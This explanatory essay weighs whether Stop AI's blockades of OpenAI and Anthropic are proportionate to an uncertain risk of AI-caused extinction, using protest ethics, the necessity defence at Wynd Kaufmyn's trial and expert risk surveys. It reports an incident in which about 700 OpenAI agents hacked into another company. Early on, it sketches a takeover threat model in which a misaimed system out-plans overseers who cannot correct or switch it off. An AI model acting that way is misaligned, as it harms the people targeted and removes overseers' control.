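# Is disruptive protest proportionate to an uncertain catastrophe from AI?

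## What does it mean for a protest to be proportionate?

Stop AI is a loosely organised group of activists in the San Francisco Bay Area who want a permanent international ban on AI development. They believe that AI will probably lead to human extinction, according to Gazetteer SF's *Stop AI protestor sentenced to jail hopes to reconnect with Rafael Mandelman*. The SF District Attorney's *Jury Convicts Woman of Trespassing and Interfering with Business After Chaining Doors* (2026) gives the prosecutors' account of one of the group's protests. On Saturday 22 February 2025, several members chained and locked the front door of the San Francisco headquarters of OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, and sat down in front of it. OpenAI called 911. The police told the protesters that they were on private property and could carry on from the public pavement a few feet away. When they refused to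 move, the officers cited them and cut the chain.

Blocking a door burdens many people. Employees who want to go in lose time, and a chain also closes a way out. The company loses some work and has to deal with the disturbance. Couriers, neighbours and passers-by have to go around. The city pays for the officers, who could have been answering another call, and later for prosecutors and a courtroom. Protesters can also be jailed. *69-Year-Old AI Protester Jailed After Blocking OpenAI HQ* (IBTimes UK, 2026) reported that one of them, Wynd Kaufmyn, received a 14-day sentence. Most of these burdens are modest, and the choice of a Saturday probably reduced some of them, but they are close to certain.

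The protesters hoped to prevent a far greater harm. Extinction-scale harm from AI means the death of every human being, or of so many that the survivors could never recover. The fear is that it could come from artificial superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses people across a broad range of tasks. Developers train such systems rather than writing out their behaviour line by line, and they may have no reliable way to check beforehand what aims the training has produced. If a system had the wrong aims and could out-plan its overseers, they might be unable to correct it or switch it off, and it could take control of things that people need to live. Kaufmyn argues for a ban because nobody can guarantee that a superintelligence is safe before building it. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, testified at her trial about how difficult such a guarantee would be. IBTimes UK noted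 that experts remain divided over whether a catastrophe will happen, when it would happen and how severe it would be.

### Two names for what happened at the door

The sit-in was civil disobedience, which is deliberate, public and usually nonviolent law-breaking meant to change a law, policy or practice. When Rosa Parks refused to give up her seat on a segregated bus in Montgomery, Alabama, in 1955, she broke the rule she opposed. Candice Delmas and Kimberley Brownlee, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Civil Disobedience*, call this direct disobedience. They call it indirect when protesters break a law they don't object to, as when anti-war protesters trespass at a government building. Stop AI's sit-in was indirect, because its members did not object to the law of trespass.

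The sit-in was also direct action, which is a separate idea despite the similar name. Direct action is protest that itself obstructs the activity it opposes. People who occupy a coal-burning power plant, unlike those who hold placards outside its gates, stop it from burning coal for a while. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) calls occupations and blockades of this sort "obstruction for the climate" and distinguishes them from sabotage because they damage no property.

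Neither label determines how much harm a protest does, and nonviolence doesn't either. Delmas and Brownlee cite the legal philosopher Joseph Raz's point that a roadblock on an important highway, or a legal strike by ambulance workers, may do more harm than a minor act of vandalism.

### Proportionality and necessity

A protest is proportionate if the harm it does is not excessive relative to the harm the protesters mean to prevent. Philosophers have developed this idea most fully for self-defence and war, and much of the vocabulary comes from there. Jeff McMahan, in *Proportionate Defense* (2013–14), separates proportionality from necessity, which people often confuse with it. One judges proportionality by comparing a defensive act with doing nothing about the threat, and necessity by comparing it with the other means of averting the same threat.

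An act can be necessary but disproportionate, or the reverse. If the only way to stop someone from giving you a vicious pinch is to kill him, killing him is necessary but wildly disproportionate, so you have to put up with the pinch. If a passer-by smashes a car window to rescue a child from the heat when the door was unlocked, the act is proportionate, because a child's life matters far more than a window, but it is unnecessary.

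The officers' offer of the pavement bears on necessity. If a sit-in a few feet away would have drawn as much attention and put as much pressure on OpenAI, the chain was unnecessary, however grave the danger from AI may be. The protesters could reply that hardly anyone would have noticed them there. McMahan allows that a milder means can rule out a harsher one even if it is slightly less likely to work, provided it spares bystanders a great deal of harm. Whether protesters have exhausted petitions, lobbying and voting is also a question about necessity. Even if nothing lawful would work, a blockade could still place too great a burden on other people.

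Some writers combine the two requirements. Brownlee (2023) calls the combination "parsimony" in *Expert Report*, which she submitted to a court in British Columbia in a case against two climate activists. A parsimonious act is no more severe than necessary to avert the threat, and not significantly more severe than the threat itself. She adds that a parsimonious act need not succeed.

That last point matters because writers on just war commonly list a reasonable chance of success as a separate condition, and few protests against a worldwide danger would meet it. The chance of success can instead be one of the numbers used to weigh a protest. The usual tool is expected value, which is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. A raffle ticket with a one in a hundred chance of winning $500, and otherwise nothing, has an expected value of $5, so someone who cares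 only about the money should pay up to $5 for it. By this measure, a protest can be proportionate even if it is unlikely to succeed, but one that could not possibly change anything has no benefit to weigh against the harm it causes.

### Harm to whom?

So far, an hour lost by an executive has counted the same as an hour lost by a courier. McMahan would count them differently if the executive were liable. A person is liable to a harm if, through her own conduct, she has lost the right that others not impose it on her, so imposing it does not wrong her. She can be liable to a harm without deserving it. In McMahan's example, a driver looks at her phone for a moment and is about to run over a pedestrian. He thinks the driver would be liable to be killed if that were the only way to save the pedestrian, although she certainly doesn't deserve to die.

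The harm a person can be liable to is limited by how much unjustified harm he will otherwise cause and how responsible he is for it. Within that limit, his liability depends on the available means of defence. A man who charges at someone with a meat cleaver is liable to be killed if the victim has only a flame-thrower, but only to be shot in the leg if the victim also has a pistol and is a good marksman. Necessity is therefore part of liability. If protesting on the pavement would have served Stop AI just as well, even an executive who was fully responsible for a grave danger would not have been liable to the chain.

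Narrow proportionality concerns harm to people who are liable to bear some. Shoving a pickpocket to get a wallet back may satisfy it, but breaking both his arms does not. Wide proportionality concerns harm to people who are not liable to bear any, such as a shopper knocked over by the same shove or a bystander at a blockade. A bystander here is someone the protest harms who has no relevant part in creating the danger. Such harm must be justified as the lesser evil, and McMahan requires the harm averted to be "substantially greater" than the harm caused. For example, he judges an air strike disproportionate if it would save 20 civilians but kill 10 others as a side effect.

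One person's loss can fall under both headings. If a manager at an AI company were liable to lose one hour and a blockade took three, the other two hours would need a lesser-evil justification, much as the courier's lost time does. Whether anyone at such a company is liable to lose anything is a separate dispute.

### Singer and Skladany's test for protests

In a September 2024 essay for Project Syndicate, the moral philosopher Peter Singer and Martin Skladany adapted the wartime idea of proportionality to protest. In war, the rule forbids killing hundreds of civilians to reach a single enemy commander. Climate activists had by then disrupted Wimbledon and thrown soup at the glass over famous paintings, and European governments were responding with fines and detentions. The essay's "protest proportionality principle" has four factors.

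One factor is the number of protesters. A million marchers can't avoid blocking traffic, and their turnout suggests that something may be badly wrong. Neither justification applies to five people who block a road. The second factor is how important the issue is relative to the inconvenience, and an important enough issue can justify disruption by even a tiny group. The third is whether the activists intend to cause significant inconvenience or try to limit it. Singer and Skladany acknowledge that disruption is tempting because it is the easiest way to get into the news, even when it may turn the public against the cause, but they recommend inventive protests instead, such as planting trees in a public park without permission. The last factor is whom the protest inconveniences. It is harder to justify a dozen people stopping thousands from driving to work or school than a dozen interrupting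 a politician's meeting with corporate lobbyists.

McMahan gives a reason to take intention seriously. He sets a much stricter limit on harm used as a means than on harm caused as a side effect. He suggests that killing five innocent people might be proportionate as a side effect of saving 100, yet disproportionate as a means of saving even 300. A march may slow traffic as a side effect, but protesters who padlock a door are using obstruction as a means.

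The four factors give a mixed result for the sit-in at OpenAI's door. The protesters were few and meant to obstruct, which counts against them. In their favour, they mostly obstructed employees of the company whose conduct they objected to, and they didn't delay emergency help for anyone. The judgement then depends almost entirely on how important the issue is, and the principle gives no way to assess that.

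In the climate case, Singer and Skladany can treat the importance of the cause as known, since climate change has already harmed millions of people. Their uncertainty is about whether the protest will work, and they argue that "even a small chance" of waking people up outweighs the disappointment of tourists who cannot see the Mona Lisa. With AI, there is a second uncertainty, because there may be no catastrophe to prevent. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at one in ten and someone who puts it at one in a million can agree about everything that happened at a protest, apply all four factors in good faith and still reach opposite verdicts. Singer and Skladany concede that their principle will not yield precise answers, but this disagreement is much larger than the imprecision they concede.

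They also write that if protesters are wrong about their cause, the protest may be unethical even when the inconvenience is minor. It is unclear what "wrong" should mean here. Suppose a theatre manager has good grounds for thinking there is a one in ten chance of a bomb and clears the building, but there is no bomb. The manager still did the right thing. A protest against a danger that never arrives might be similar, or it might be like emptying the theatre every night because of a stranger's hunch. Telling these cases apart requires a rule for how probability affects importance, and the four factors do not include one. McMahan's view that proportionality is an objective fact, independent of anyone's beliefs, doesn't help if it makes the answer depend on what would actually have happened. People cannot know that when they decide whether to protest, and no one might ever know it if the catastrophe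 left no survivors.

### Cost, risk reduction and loss

Let C be the harm a protest causes, L the loss if the catastrophe happens, and d the amount by which that one protest lowers the probability of catastrophe. The question is whether d × L justifies C, when C is certain but people dispute both d and the probability of catastrophe.

The two disputes are connected. A protest cannot remove more risk than there is, so anyone who thinks the danger is negligible must think d is negligible too. Suppose a protest removes one millionth of the risk of extinction from AI. If the probability of extinction is 10 per cent, d is one in ten million. If the probability is 0.1 per cent, d is one in a billion.

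Even people who agree on the danger can disagree about d. Chaining one door for part of a Saturday hardly slows a large company's research, so almost all of d depends on reporters covering the protest, some of the public becoming worried, and governments or companies eventually acting differently. Each step can fail, and some can backfire, making d negative and the situation worse. There is a little evidence from climate protest. Anthropocene Magazine's *The backlash paradox of radical climate protests* (2025) describes two studies in which 178 Australian psychology students and 511 people in the UK read about protests with either moderate tactics, such as a peaceful rally, or extreme ones, such as blockading property and spray-painting it. The researchers concluded that disruptive protest may raise awareness and also alienate the public from the activists, but they found no evidence that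 it reduces support for the cause. This is mildly reassuring for protesters, though people's reactions to a written description don't show whether a protest would change AI policy.

If McMahan is right, C also depends on who loses the hours and dollars, because an hour lost by a bystander needs more justification than an hour lost by a liable person. He counts only the effects that an act causes, so C leaves out what the protesters might have achieved by spending their Saturday on something else. He also observes that a benefit can offset an economic harm when both go to the same people, which seldom happens in war. Extinction is different because the courier and the receptionist would die with everyone else. If the protest lowers that risk, they share the benefit, whether or not they would have agreed to give up their time.

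Views on how to weigh C against d × L fall into three families. On the expected-value view, a protest is proportionate if d × L exceeds C, so even a tiny d can justify a real burden on others if L is large enough. On threshold views, protesters may impose such a burden only if the danger reaches some level of probability or evidence, or if the expected benefit exceeds C by a wide margin. On precautionary views, a sufficiently serious threat permits or even requires action before anyone has established how probable it is.

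## What have AI protesters blocked, and how did a jury judge it?

The February 2025 blockade was one of a series. Guido Reichstadter, a leading member of Stop AI, said the group had been blocking OpenAI's doors since the previous October, according to KQED's *OpenAI critic arrested for SF protest ahead of activist group's criminal trial*. Levy (2025), in *Trial for Stop-AI activists begins*, described a 2024 blockade in which three members chained themselves to the doors to stop employees from going to work. Neither report includes how long the earlier blockades lasted or how many employees they delayed. Any employees arriving for work at the time probably lost more than anyone did in February.

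The protest of 22 February 2025 is better documented. About 35 people gathered outside the building, according to Golden Gate Xpress' *Protesters gather against OpenAI, show support for Suchir Balaji*. KTVU's *'Stop AI' organization protest outside OpenAI headquarters* reported that Stop AI had announced at least six people would risk arrest by sitting in front of the doors, and that police arrested three for trespassing. OpenAI's offices were closed that Saturday, according to KQED, so the blockade can have kept few people, if any, from work. Besides a ban, the protesters demanded the closure of OpenAI and a federal investigation into the death of Suchir Balaji, a former OpenAI researcher who had accused the company of breaking copyright law. The county medical examiner had ruled his death a suicide. The demand for an investigation had little to do with extinction, so averting the danger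 from AI was only part of the blockade's purpose.

On Monday 10 August 2026, more than 30 student activists occupied the lobby of the Washington building that houses OpenAI's lobbying office. They stayed for two hours, until police arrested 13 of them for unlawful entry (Wilkins, 2026, *Protesters Arrested After Storming OpenAI Lobbying Office*). The climate group Sunrise Movement and the anti-AI group QuitGPT organised the protest. A student organiser cited jobs, drinking water and the technology industry's money in elections as reasons for it. A defence of the occupation would have to rest on these harms, which are much smaller than extinction.

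Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, went public on 19 November 2026. More than 100 people demonstrated outside its San Francisco headquarters, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's $1.7 Trillion IPO Draws Protest Over 'Terrifying' Prospect of AI*. Former researchers from Anthropic and OpenAI joined a rally against recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop their own successors without human involvement. At noon, members of Stop AI sat down in front of the entrance. Police arrested four of them at the building owner's request and issued citations, according to KTVU's *Anthropic's Wall Street debut met with protests in San Francisco*. The KTVU article does not give the time when police cleared the doors.

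Stop AI activists also attended a blockade that other groups had organised against Palantir, a data-analysis company, over its work for US immigration enforcement and the Israeli military. On 26 June 2025, between 130 and 200 people protested outside the company's Palo Alto office. Dodds (2025), in *Protesters blockade Palantir's offices calling for an end to 'totalitarian police surveillance'*, reported that they blocked the street and that police arrested nobody. In New York, about 35 people linked arms across the entrance to another Palantir office, and police arrested six.

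None of these reports includes an estimate of the disruption to other people, and OpenAI did not respond to KQED's requests for comment. A rough estimate would require the number of people delayed and the length of the delay. For example, if a blocked entrance delayed 200 employees by half an hour each, they would lose 100 working hours in total. The time lost in February 2025 was probably close to zero. At Anthropic, at noon on a Thursday, it could have been much higher, or very low if people could use another door.

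The protests also burdened police and may have frightened employees, which a count of hours doesn't capture. In Washington, police had to take the 13 students to three different stations. In November 2025 OpenAI locked down its offices because of threats that authorities believed came from a co-founder of Stop AI, KQED reported. The next day Stop AI said publicly that it feared he might get a weapon, and he has since left the group. The blockades were nonviolent, but an employee who finds a chained door after such a threat may not know that.

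### The case against Wynd Kaufmyn

Kaufmyn taught computer science at City College of San Francisco for more than 40 years. Prosecutors charged her along with Reichstadter and Sam Kirchner, another member of the group, and she was the first to stand trial in the city. KQED reported that the three admitted obstructing OpenAI's business and said they were going to court to draw attention to their cause. Kaufmyn's lawyer, Rose Mishaan, planned to argue necessity, the defence that someone broke the law to prevent a greater harm.

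The defence also wanted to question Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, who has described the worst case for AI as "lights out for all of us". An investigator from the Public Defender's Office served him with a subpoena, according to Futurism's *Legal Trouble*. Gazetteer SF's *A Stop AI activist is standing trial after blockading OpenAI HQ* (2026) reported that a judge quashed it in December 2025, before the trial began. Altman's testimony could have mattered because jurors who distrust outside experts may take a danger more seriously when the person building the technology admits it.

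Stuart Russell testified, but in June 2026 the jury convicted Kaufmyn on all four counts. The San Francisco District Attorney listed them as interfering with a business, trespassing with intent to interfere with a business, unlawful assembly and refusing to disperse at a riot. The last offence, under Section 409 of California's Penal Code, also covers staying at an unlawful assembly after a warning to leave, so the conviction does not mean there was a riot.

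Judge Michael Begert dismissed the business-interference count "because of first amendment issues", Mishaan told Gazetteer SF. The First Amendment to the US Constitution protects speech and peaceful assembly, and California's business-interference statute exempts constitutionally protected activity. That may be why Begert dismissed the count, but the press reported no explanation other than Mishaan's. The dismissal didn't fully clear Kaufmyn of obstruction, because her trespass conviction also rested on an intent to interfere with the business. It also didn't establish that the protest was proportionate, because a court can decide that the Constitution protects an act as speech without asking whether the act prevented anything worse.

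Kaufmyn was due to serve seven days of her 14-day sentence, since each day in custody earned two days of credit. The court also ordered her to pay fines and fees, which she could work off through 128 hours of community service, and to stay at least 20 yards from OpenAI's headquarters. She surrendered on Friday 14 August 2026. IBTimes UK's *'Regain Your Humanity'* (2026) called her the first person jailed for an anti-AI protest, which is true only if we count sentences after a conviction. Reichstadter had already been in jail in December 2025, accused of breaking an order to keep away from OpenAI.

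Mishaan said she would contest Kaufmyn's stay-away order. Gazetteer SF's report on the sentence mentions no appeal against the conviction, and the coverage gives no verdict for the other two defendants. Kirchner missed a hearing in November 2025, and a judge issued a warrant for his arrest. Reichstadter was speaking through a megaphone outside Anthropic a year later.

The prosecution and the defendant drew opposite lessons from the case. Brooke Jenkins, the district attorney, said the jury had rejected the notion that protesters can "endanger public safety as a means to an end". She added that every other right depends on public safety, and she thanked the police for accommodating the protest. In describing the evidence, her office emphasized that officers had offered the pavement, but it did not identify anyone the chain had endangered. Still, a locked exit is dangerous in a fire, and people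 who chain a door from outside can't be certain that nobody is behind it. In the prosecution's view, Kaufmyn could have expressed her full message without closing someone else's door.

Kaufmyn asked people what they would do if they believed, as she did, that there was a credible risk of human extinction within one to three years. She called it unconscionable that executives who know the dangers carry on regardless, according to an NDTV report on a Guardian article. She was surprised that jurors who had heard Russell could convict her, and said it had made her "disappointed in humans". At a press conference before the trial, David Krueger, an AI researcher whose nonprofit has loose ties to Stop AI, said the companies had in effect put a gun to everyone's head and expected people to lie down and take it. If he is even roughly right, blocking the door of a closed office for a few hours is a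 very small imposition. A protest on the pavement would also not have achieved what the group wanted, which was to obstruct the company and be seen doing it.

### What California requires for necessity

A defendant who pleads necessity accepts that she did the forbidden thing and claims she was justified. The textbook case is a hiker who breaks into a locked cabin to survive a blizzard. California's standard jury instruction, CALCRIM No. 3403, requires the defendant to prove each of the following:

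- she acted in an emergency to prevent significant bodily harm or evil to herself or someone else;
- she had no adequate legal alternative;
- her acts did not create a greater danger than the one avoided;
- she actually believed that her acts were necessary to prevent the harm;
- a reasonable person would have believed this too;
- she did not substantially contribute to the emergency.

She has to show that each is more likely true than not, a lower standard than the proof beyond reasonable doubt that prosecutors must meet.

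Kaufmyn could probably meet some of these requirements easily. She accepted jail for her belief, which is good evidence that she held it, and she did not build the technology she fears. Reasonableness is harder to show, because a reasonable person must have thought the act itself was necessary. A juror could accept everything Russell said about how hard it is to guarantee that a superintelligence is safe and still doubt that locking a closed office would prevent anything.

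The requirement that she had no legal alternative is even harder to meet. She could have protested on the pavement or worked through politics. After the conviction, Kaufmyn told Gazetteer SF that the group was turning its attention to City Hall, because legislators are "the ones that need to stop those companies". A prosecutor could call this an admission that lawful routes had been open all along. The group could answer that an *adequate* alternative must have some chance of working in time.

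Of the six requirements, the comparison of harms is closest to proportionality. A defendant can meet it even if the harms are equal, since it only rules out creating a *greater* danger. That is laxer than McMahan's standard for harm to people who are not liable. The instruction also does not distinguish harm to an executive from harm to a passer-by.

Jurors could understand "the one avoided" in two ways. If they compare a chained door with human extinction, Kaufmyn easily wins, and so would almost any protester with the same fear. If they compare the door with only the part of the danger that the sit-in removed, they are comparing C with d × L, and she has to persuade them that the sit-in made some difference. The two comparisons give the same result for the hiker, because breaking into the cabin removes nearly all the danger, but they differ enormously for a protester.

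Kaufmyn has to prove that there was an emergency. The standard of proof, "more likely than not", governs how sure jurors must be that the risk existed, but it doesn't by itself settle how large the risk had to be, and the instruction gives no number. A juror who puts the chance of extinction at one in ten might decide that she hasn't met the standard, even though a one in ten chance that a building is on fire is surely an emergency for the people inside.

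### Is a danger years away an emergency?

Californian courts have described necessity as a response to harm in the immediate future. This restriction has a sensible basis, because a distant danger leaves time for lawful action and predictions about it are more likely to be wrong. Kaufmyn's own estimate of one to three years until the end of humanity is a long time for a criminal defence whose usual examples are fires and storms.

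Planning a protest can count against the defendant. A judge in an animal-rights case saw "some inherent conflict" between an immediate danger and organising an event to combat it, according to the transcript *Necessity Ruling from Vol. 10* (Nonhuman Rights Project, 2025). The same objection applies to Stop AI, which announced its sit-in beforehand. But the objection seems too strong as a general rule. If people learn on Monday that a river will flood on Thursday, they can organise a working party for Wednesday, and the flood is still an emergency.

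A better argument for the protesters is that the last chance to prevent a harm may come well before the harm itself. If companies might soon build a system that nobody could switch off, the time to act would be before they built it. Reichstadter made a similar point when he said that people were being pushed towards a cliff and "no one knows how close that edge is".

This helps answer the objection that the harm is distant, but the crew can point to a place beyond which steering is useless. The protesters could not show that 22 February 2025 was near such a point, or that waiting another month would have done any harm. If nobody knows when that point will come, the defence would apply equally to a blockade on any day for years. A court may reasonably leave such a danger to legislatures, even if it thinks the danger is real and outweighs the inconvenience of a blockade.

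### Did the jury weigh the harms?

The jurors may never have made the comparison. A judge instructs a jury on necessity only if enough evidence supports the defence, and can refuse to do so even after hearing the evidence for it. When the trial opened, Kaufmyn did not know whether the judge would allow the defence. She guessed that the trial would last about ten days if he did, and less otherwise.

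Later reports suggest, but don't establish, that the jury considered the necessity defence and turned it down. NDTV relayed Krueger's remark that the jury had "rejected" the defence. The Israeli news site ynet's *הראשונה בעולם* (2026) reported that the jurors were not convinced that Kaufmyn's fear justified breaking the law. However, people might loosely say either thing after any conviction of a defendant who had publicly claimed necessity, and neither statement mentions a jury instruction.

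Russell's testimony is better evidence. Kaufmyn did not deny the blockade, so an expert on the dangers of AI could add little except on necessity, and a judge who had already ruled out that defence would normally have excluded him. The jury therefore probably did receive the instruction on necessity. But the judge could have admitted Russell's testimony for a narrower purpose, such as explaining Kaufmyn's state of mind, or could have refused the instruction after hearing all the evidence. The press coverage and the district attorney's announcement do not show whether the judge gave the instruction, so confirming it would require the court's record.

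If the jurors received no instruction, they only had to decide whether Kaufmyn had committed the offences, so their verdict is no evidence about proportionality. If they did receive it, the verdict is still weak evidence. It was a general verdict, meaning the jurors answered "guilty" or "not guilty" on each count without giving reasons. Kaufmyn had to prove all six elements, so failing to prove any one was enough to lose. One juror might have voted to convict because extinction seemed far-fetched, and another because the pavement was an adequate alternative, even if that juror thought extinction likely and the sit-in trivial by comparison.

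Jenkins therefore reads too much into the verdict when she takes it as a message about protesters who endanger the public. Kaufmyn's disappointment may be misplaced for the same reason, since jurors could have taken Russell's warning seriously and still convicted her. An acquittal wouldn't have shown that the blockade was proportionate either. Jurors sometimes acquit because they like a defendant or dislike a law, and they don't have to give their reasons.

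### A tax office and a pipeline

In *United States v. Schoon* (1991), the federal appeals court for the western United States gave unusually sweeping reasons for rejecting a necessity defence. About 30 people had entered a tax office in Tucson, Arizona, to protest against American involvement in El Salvador. They chanted, splashed imitation blood on the counters and walls, and obstructed the office's work. The trial judge refused to let them argue necessity. The appeals court agreed, and also held that the defence is never available for indirect civil disobedience.

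The court treated necessity as a broadly utilitarian defence, under which a crime is justified when it does more good than harm. It then argued that indirect protest can't pass this test, for three reasons. A policy that Congress has lawfully adopted does not legally count as a harm. Obstructing a tax office would not stop killings in El Salvador unless somebody else, such as Congress, then chose to act. And protesters always have a lawful alternative, because they can petition Congress, however unlikely it is to listen. One judge, Ferdinand Fernandez, agreed with the result but doubted that the defence should rest on utilitarian theory alone.

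Stop AI's sit-in was also indirect, but *Schoon* did not bind the San Francisco judge, who was applying state law, and part of its reasoning fits the case badly. Congress adopted the policy on El Salvador, whereas OpenAI is a private company doing something that legislators have mostly left alone. The point about other people's choices matters more, because almost all of d, the sit-in's risk reduction, depends on them. By refusing to count effects that depend on other people's choices, the *Schoon* court in effect set d at zero for nearly every protest of this kind. This may be a workable rule for trials, where such effects are very hard to prove, but it is false as a claim about consequences, because protests sometimes change what governments do.

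Climate protesters in Massachusetts had more success in 2018. Thirteen people had obstructed construction of a gas pipeline in West Roxbury, a neighbourhood of Boston, some by climbing into the trench. They objected to the pipeline's contribution to climate change, and residents also feared an explosion because the route passed a working quarry. Shortly before the trial, prosecutors reduced the criminal charges to civil infractions, roughly equivalent to a parking ticket, so no jury was needed. Judge Mary Ann Driscoll let the defendants explain why they had acted and found them not responsible by reason of necessity.

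The people in the trench could explain more simply than Kaufmyn how their protest would work. While they were there, they stopped the crew from laying that stretch of pipe, without having to persuade a politician first. A chain on a closed office doesn't interrupt a model's training, which runs on computers elsewhere. The Massachusetts defendants also faced much lighter consequences, and a judge may find it easier to excuse an infraction than a crime. Driscoll's decision doesn't bind other courts, and she wrote no opinion comparing the pipeline's delay with the harm it was meant to prevent.

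## Whose estimate of the risk should count?

People who block a door impose a burden on others based on their own estimate of the danger. Some AI researchers are about as worried as Kaufmyn, while others think the danger is close to zero.

### The newest estimates

AI Impacts, a research group, has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016. It ran the latest survey in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), the group emailed 19,874 addresses belonging to people who had published at six leading AI venues in 2023. About one in ten replied, and the group analysed 1,580 of the responses.

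In one question, respondents estimated the probability that future progress in AI will cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 10 per cent, up from 5 per cent in the 2023 survey, and the mean was 18.3 per cent. Hanania reports in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* that the middle half of the answers ranged from 1 to 25 per cent. AI Impacts cautioned that the sample probably contains too few researchers from the leading companies, who now publish less at these venues.

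Between 19 May and 10 June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel of AI experts about a different outcome. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* defines a catastrophe as AI directly causing the deaths of more than 10 per cent of the people alive at the start of a five-year period. If AI progresses slowly and is still only a capable assistant in 2030, the median expert puts the chance of this at 0.08 per cent by 2030 and 2 per cent by 2100. If AI progresses so rapidly that it can match or surpass the best humans at mental and physical tasks by 2030, the figures are 1 per cent and 10 per cent.

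An earlier tournament by the same institute produced an estimate of near 3 per cent for extinction this century, according to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*. Even in that tournament, specialists' estimates differed roughly tenfold from those of superforecasters, people with an excellent record in earlier prediction contests, as Kauk notes in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026).

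Individual estimates vary more widely. Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment, put the chance of extinction within the next decade above 10 per cent, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, says about 50 per cent without giving a date. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly says 70 per cent within three years if nobody regulates AI or coordinates a slowdown. Both figures appear in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026). The estimates listed in *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) range from 99.9 per cent, from the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, to less than 0.01 per cent, from Yann LeCun, a pioneer of the methods behind today's AI.

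### Why the estimates differ so much

Some of the apparent disagreement arises because people are answering different questions. The median researcher gave a 10 per cent chance of extinction or disempowerment at any time in the future. The panel gave the same figure for the chance that a tenth of humanity dies by 2100, assuming rapid progress. Hubinger's "more than 10 per cent" is much more alarming than either, because he means the chance that everyone dies within ten years. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, complain that writers on both sides use "existential", "catastrophic" and "extreme" risk interchangeably.

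Estimates of the risk are higher when the threshold for catastrophe is lower. Researchers at MIT counted a million deaths, or losses of $100 billion, as a catastrophe. IDM reports that their panel of 272 experts judged 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk more than 10 per cent likely to cause one by 2030. Estimates also depend on who is asked. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that, before a public event on AI risk at Harvard, the median audience member chose the band from 40 to 60 per cent on a slightly altered version of the AI Impacts question. People who attend such an event are probably more worried than most.

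Wording can affect forecasts even within one survey. AI Impacts asked researchers when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, and separately when people could automate every occupation. Researchers gave even odds of the first by 2042 and of the second by 2098. The two questions sound very similar, and Portfolio says AI Impacts could not fully explain the 56-year gap.

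Even people who answered an identical question could disagree enormously, because there are no past cases to count. An insurer can estimate the risk of a house fire from the number of houses and the number of fires, but no such figures exist for superintelligence. Forecasters have to reason through a series of steps instead: someone builds a superintelligence, it has the wrong aims, people fail to stop it, and it kills everyone. Suppose one person gives each step an 80 per cent chance, assuming that the earlier steps have happened. Multiplying the four chances together gives 41 per cent. Another person, who gives each step 10 per cent, ends up at 0.01 per cent. Their estimates differ by a factor of eight at each step, and over four steps this multiplies to a factor of about four thousand.

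The sceptics tend to reject particular steps. Melanie Mitchell, a professor at the Santa Fe Institute, doubts that a superintelligence would fail to care about human values, and calls the fear of extinction "very unlikely and speculative". Eric Xing, who has doctorates in microbiology and computer science, doubts the last step. He says in Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers* that making a deadly virus depends on getting the sequence, temperature and order of assembly right, and that an attempt would more likely fail. Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project replies that a clever enough system could trick a person into doing the laboratory work. Events can help us judge some of these steps. In summer 2026 about 700 of OpenAI's agents hacked into another company, which is evidence that developers can lose control of their systems, but not that this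 would kill everyone.

Heidy Khlaaf, a former safety engineer at OpenAI, objects that a scientific claim must be open to disproof. Shendruk (2026) objects in *Stop trusting the extinction math* that Hubinger's figure sounds scientific but isn't based on data. They are right that nobody has measured this risk. But LeCun's figure isn't based on data either, and an unmeasured danger isn't necessarily small. In International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*, Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, says both that "Nobody knows how to estimate it" and that 10 per cent within a decade is "not an unreasonable estimate".

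### May protesters act on their own estimate?

When the possible loss is this large, a tenfold disagreement about its probability may hardly affect the conclusion of an expected-value calculation. But a courier who loses an hour to a protest can still ask why someone else's guess about the risk should justify that loss.

One reply is that protesters may act on their sincere credence, meaning their honest level of confidence that the danger is real. Kaufmyn could hardly have acted on LeCun's estimate, which she did not believe. But suppose a man dreams that a bridge will collapse, wakes up convinced and parks his lorry across the road. We may blame him less because he is sincere, but the drivers behind him still have a good complaint. The same rule would also allow someone who was certain that AI was about to cure cancer to chain the doors of a regulator that was slowing it down. California's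 necessity instruction also requires more than sincerity.

A more plausible view is that protesters may act on an evidence-based credence, the degree of confidence that the available evidence supports. The theatre manager who had good grounds to fear a bomb meets this standard, although there was no bomb. But the evidence about AI doesn't support a single number, and careful people who consider all of it can put the risk of catastrophe at 1 per cent or 30 per cent.

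The test still rules some things out. A protester who quotes the AI Impacts median as the chance that everyone will die leaves out half of the survey question. Someone who has read only writers who agree with her has not looked at the evidence. Kaufmyn's "credible risk" of extinction within one to three years is harder to judge. If she meant a risk of around 1 per cent, that matches the panel's median expert forecast for 2030 under rapid progress, but the forecast is for a disaster far smaller than extinction. If she meant that extinction was likely within three years, she went well beyond what most experts in these surveys believe.

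### Can we take the average of the experts?

Averaging experts' estimates would stop protesters from relying on only the most alarming one. The average would not clearly weaken their case, since about half of the researchers in the AI Impacts survey put the risk at 10 per cent or more. If nearly all of the researchers had put it at 0.01 per cent, a protester would need a very good reason to trust her own higher estimate.

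However, someone has to decide which experts to include and how to average their estimates. If we include only Yampolskiy and LeCun, and treat LeCun's figure as exactly 0.01 per cent, the ordinary mean is about 50 per cent. The geometric mean, which is the square root of the product of the two estimates, is about 1 per cent. Forecasters have arguments for different ways of averaging, but no one can check which works best for extinction.

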